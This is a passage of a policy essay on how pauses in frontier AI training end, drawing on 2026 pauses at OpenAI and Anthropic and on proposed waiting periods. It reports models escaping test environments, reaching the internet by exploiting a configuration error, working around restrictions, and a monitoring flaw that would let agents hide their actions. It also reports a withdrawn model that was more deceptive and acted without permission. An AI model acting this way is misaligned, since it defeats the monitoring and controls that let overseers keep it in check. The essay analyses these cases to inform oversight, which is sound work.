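Barnett's lasting bans also imposed large losses on relatively few people. Hardly anyone had a business in human cloning, and the nuclear powers could continue their tests underground. A pause on AI would cost some of the world's richest companies a great deal, and they would press every year for it to end. The repeated loosening of limits on computer exports suggests that a pause is more likely to end too early than to last forever. However, once inspectors and rival industries depended on the pause, they would have reasons to defend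 it.

Another reply, from Carlsmith's essay, is that if a stronger AI system really can't be built safely, a long pause is the right result, and ending it because it has lasted too long means accepting a catastrophe. The objection to a long pause is strongest where AI would be safe but nobody can demonstrate it. A government can't tell which of these situations it is in from the length of the pause.

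Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, proposes a standard that does not require proof. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. People alive today will die of disease and old age if nothing changes, and superintelligence might prevent that. He finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting when only the interests of people alive today count.

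A rough calculation shows when a pause could end. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7% of the world's population. Suppose superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths if it went well and kill everyone if it went badly. If every death counts equally, another year of delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.7 percentage points. A government using this rule might lift a pause while the risk was still 20%, if further research had almost stopped reducing it.

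At least for someone who accepts the assumptions, this would be a sensible exit that relies on none of the three grounds. But the assumptions are very strong. Superintelligence might prevent far fewer deaths than assumed, and the calculation ignores everyone who would be born later. If future generations count, extinction is a far greater loss, and a much smaller yearly reduction in risk would justify waiting.

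Officials would also need to know how much another year of research lowers the risk. Independent assessors could compare estimates of the risk from the beginning and end of the year. But a difference of 0.7 percentage points would probably be far smaller than their margin of error, so officials could not tell whether the pause was worth continuing.

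## How AI companies ended their own pauses in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their own work in 2026 over safety concerns, and then had to decide when to resume. Their decisions are the closest so far to real examples of how a halt on frontier AI training ends.

### OpenAI in August

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives two reasons for slowing down. In July, OpenAI's agents got out of a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks in the company's safety policy.

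OpenAI ended its slowdown in stages. Immediately after the break-in, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed this work item by item and restarted some of it under new controls. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber risks.

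Some of OpenAI's restart conditions were much clearer than others. Work on Astra could resume once engineers had moved it to an environment that met the strictest security rules, and an engineer can check whether a workload has moved. A significant number of these workloads were still waiting on 18 August. For the largest run, OpenAI wanted to validate its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", but did not say how much evidence would be enough. OpenAI judged for itself whether it had met either condition.

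OpenAI set a stricter rule for its daily monitoring. If the monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computation it covers, so the company will have a reason to loosen the rule.

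On 1 September, four days after the largest run restarted, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had resumed its largest run while its estimate of the hazard was rising. This could have been reasonable if its safeguards had improved enough, as England's had before it reopened in 2021. However, most of the evidence about OpenAI's safeguards was inside the company.

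### OpenAI in September

The next pause began after a research model used a configuration error during training to get limited access to the internet. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that the model was supposed to identify the author of a blog post. When its search tool didn't help, it found a way to question a public chatbot. In July, OpenAI had described a similarly persistent model, which often kept trying to get around restrictions where earlier models would have stopped and gone back to the user. The monitoring system detected the September breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic stop failed, and someone had to end the run by hand about two and a half hours later.

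OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place.

The incident almost certainly happened on 20 September, although press reports disagree about the date. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, an early Reuters report by Singh, gives 2 September, as does the version that NDTV published. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, IT之家's Chinese summary of a later OpenAI post, gives 20 September. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which also points to 20 September.

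During the pause, OpenAI cut its training systems off from the live internet, had teams of AI agents try to break out of them, and fixed the weaknesses they found. According to The Tribune, OpenAI found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitoring system detecting them. This is a modest standard, because harder ways might remain. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened, so outsiders had little chance to question the decision beforehand.

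Some restrictions continued. OpenAI will not resume training the model that got out, and Diario TI reports that frontier training will stay off the internet until better safeguards justify wider access. The company has not said what those safeguards would be. American biologists faced a similarly open-ended restriction because its wording included "at least until."

METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, had examined OpenAI's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each sent one researcher, who had access to internal code, documents and some of the technical staff. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards,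 but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also notes. OpenAI received a 61-page report and had the right to redact the public summary.

Their review ended more than five weeks before the September incident, so it could not establish whether OpenAI's September repairs worked.

IT之家 reports that a new system lets OpenAI stop further output from its research models within 35 seconds of an order, so the company can quickly interrupt a mistaken restart. But stopping a model would not undo any training that had already made it more capable.

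OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not one of the models in the September pause. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base, so it withheld this version without giving up the underlying capability.

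### Safety cases before training

On 29 September, two days before it resumed training, OpenAI published guidelines for safer reinforcement learning, which called for developers to work towards safety cases for training. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) notes that aviation and nuclear power already use such cases. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (The Indian Express) reports that OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous for AI as in those industries, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

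*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments about deploying a system. A safety case for training is harder to make because the finished model does not exist yet. An aircraft manufacturer can test the finished aircraft before it carries passengers, but an AI developer would have to argue that it is safe to keep training a model when nobody has seen how it will later behave.

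Much of the argument then has to be about whether the model could get out of its surroundings and whether anyone would notice in time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) explains that the company relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of the model's alignment. Alignment matters more later, once people use the model and give it wider access.

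The guidelines also cover evidence for alignment. Developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating on its tasks, check whether it can tell when it is being tested, and set specific thresholds for blocking it. Automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning might learn to hide its intentions from the monitors. A blocking threshold could serve as a fairly clear exit criterion if a developer published it before the test.

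OpenAI was still working on a framework for these practices when it published the guidelines, so the October restart probably did not depend on a complete safety case. By 18 November, the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The committee is further from daily research but still part of the same organisation.

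thezvi was unsure whether the full plan would be enough, but thought it would be a large improvement on current practice if OpenAI really carried it out.

### Anthropic's two pauses

In September, Amodei wrote that incidents similar to OpenAI's, though less severe, had happened at Anthropic. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company had reported that it stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In these environments, a model practises tasks during reinforcement learning. The pause ended only in part. Because it covered particular environments, Anthropic could restart some without approving the rest.

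In the next pause, Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The delay did not follow an incident. Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights better against theft and improve the model's alignment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January.

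Anthropic is still doing smaller-scale research and development, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. The company has moved dozens of people from training and running models to security, alignment and monitoring, and is moving well over 100 in that direction. It has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, but the remaining risk is hard to judge from that number because nobody knows how many issues are left or how serious they are.

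The restart condition is weaker than the standard Amodei set out in September, when he wrote that companies should take adequate time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators should confirm this. Anthropic works with outside evaluators, but the January decision depends on whether the company itself is satisfied. As of 30 November, the delay had not ended.

### A waiting period that restarts with each model

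In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced the delay and proposed a law to slow the whole industry. He still opposes a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He instead proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, before a new model may help build its successors. According to Diario TI, the wait would apply only to much more capable models and would exempt safety work.

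Anthropic is trying a shorter pause. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei admits this is much less than he wants the law to require.

Each waiting period ends on a set date. The model is as capable on the last day as on the first, but researchers have had time to study it and perhaps find problems. The company may then use it to help build a successor, and a new waiting period begins when the successor is ready. The hazard remains after each wait, and each successor may increase it, but the rule can stay in force permanently.

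A wait also sets a minimum for the generation time that Ord used to show why the feedback loop cannot become infinitely fast. The table shows how many model generations a company could complete in a year.

| Time to build a successor without a wait | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

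These figures hold only if all work on the successor stops during the wait. People and older models could keep working on it, so the wait would slow progress by less than the table shows.

The wait matters more as research gets faster. If a successor takes 120 days to build, adding 14 days makes little difference. If AI systems cut the build time to almost nothing, a 14-day wait would still allow 26 generations a year, while a 90-day wait would allow about four. If each generation doubled capability, four generations would multiply it by 16 and 26 would multiply it by about 67 million. The growth models give good reasons to doubt that such doublings could continue, but the example shows why 14 days might be far too short in the situation that worries Amodei most.

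A company could also respond by making fewer, larger improvements. If the law applied only to "much more capable" models, a company might avoid it by training a series of slightly better ones. Anthropic's trial covers any new model that advances the frontier, which would make this harder.

The agency's power to extend a wait could help if researchers found a serious problem on day 80. But the agency would then need a criterion based on safeguards to decide when the extension should end. Amodei's proposal for pacing the frontier is closer to such a criterion. Officials would block the training or deployment of a model that reached certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security. He proposes no values for the thresholds.

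### Objections to the plan and the delay

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The best reply is that Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Tech Trenches accepts that there probably was a delay. But the prospectus is evidence only that Anthropic moved the date, and doesn't help an investor or a regulator judge whether January is late enough.

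It is also hard to tell how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches takes the rise as a sign that investors did not see the delay as harmful, but points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence.

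Another objection is that outsiders cannot observe self-improvement. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a New Indian Express commentary on Amodei's September essay, compares his idea of a speed limit with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests except underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. A data centre where an AI system is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

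A waiting period should be easier to check than a general speed limit, because evaluators would only have to establish whether a particular model had worked on forbidden tasks before a certain date. They would need access to internal records, but according to thezvi, AI companies have so far not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Evaluators would also have to separate safety work from capabilities work, which Davidson doubts anyone can do cleanly. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic currently decides for itself which work counts as safety work.

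Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, thinks the regulator is the plan's weak point. Freedom Bunker reports his complaint that Amodei talks at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also fears that the leading companies would write rules that keep out competitors. Amodei wants the law to cover only frontier companies, which partly addresses that fear, but a smaller company would face the full cost of the rules just as it caught up.

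Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI argues that Anthropic's lobbying aims for minimal oversight, regardless of what Amodei writes in his essays. Diario TI mentions that a draft law from Anthropic, reported in October, would have overridden state AI laws, while Amodei's new essay calls for leaving states free to go further. If the essay reflects the company's position, its lobbyists should now support the essay's stricter approach.

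### Company pauses and government controls

The models did not become less capable in any of these cases before work resumed. Companies that gave reasons for restarting cited better safeguards, as expected from the argument about AI controls. But the companies also decided which safeguards mattered and whether they were good enough, and a company losing time to its rivals has an obvious reason to approve them early.

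The pauses were also short. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, it rises by about 4% in two weeks and 14% in six, so a company that restarts after such a pause can use nearly the same methods and evidence as before. A government control might last for years, during which efficiency could rise many times over, and officials would have to judge models unlike those that existed when the control began.

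OpenAI's September pause also began with a specific fault that engineers could repair. They could close the route the model had used, search for others and restart 11 days later. A government that issued an acceleration warning would be worried that AI systems were improving faster than people could understand them. That problem has no comparable repair. Even a company that had fixed every known hole in its network might be unable to show that its next model was safe.

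Companies probably prefer pauses they expect to end soon, because they can stop the riskiest work, continue the rest and avoid promising to meet a standard they might never reach. The 2026 cases therefore provide little evidence about what happens when safeguards remain inadequate for years, or when a company wants to restart and a regulator refuses.

Pauses by single companies also leave competitors free to continue. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, the last one 12 days before Amodei announced Anthropic's delay. A paused company may restart because it is falling behind, even if it mentions only safeguards. A government control that bound every domestic company would remove some of that pressure, though foreign competitors could still create it. Officials would gain less than the companies from an early restart, but fear of blame could make them wait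 too long.
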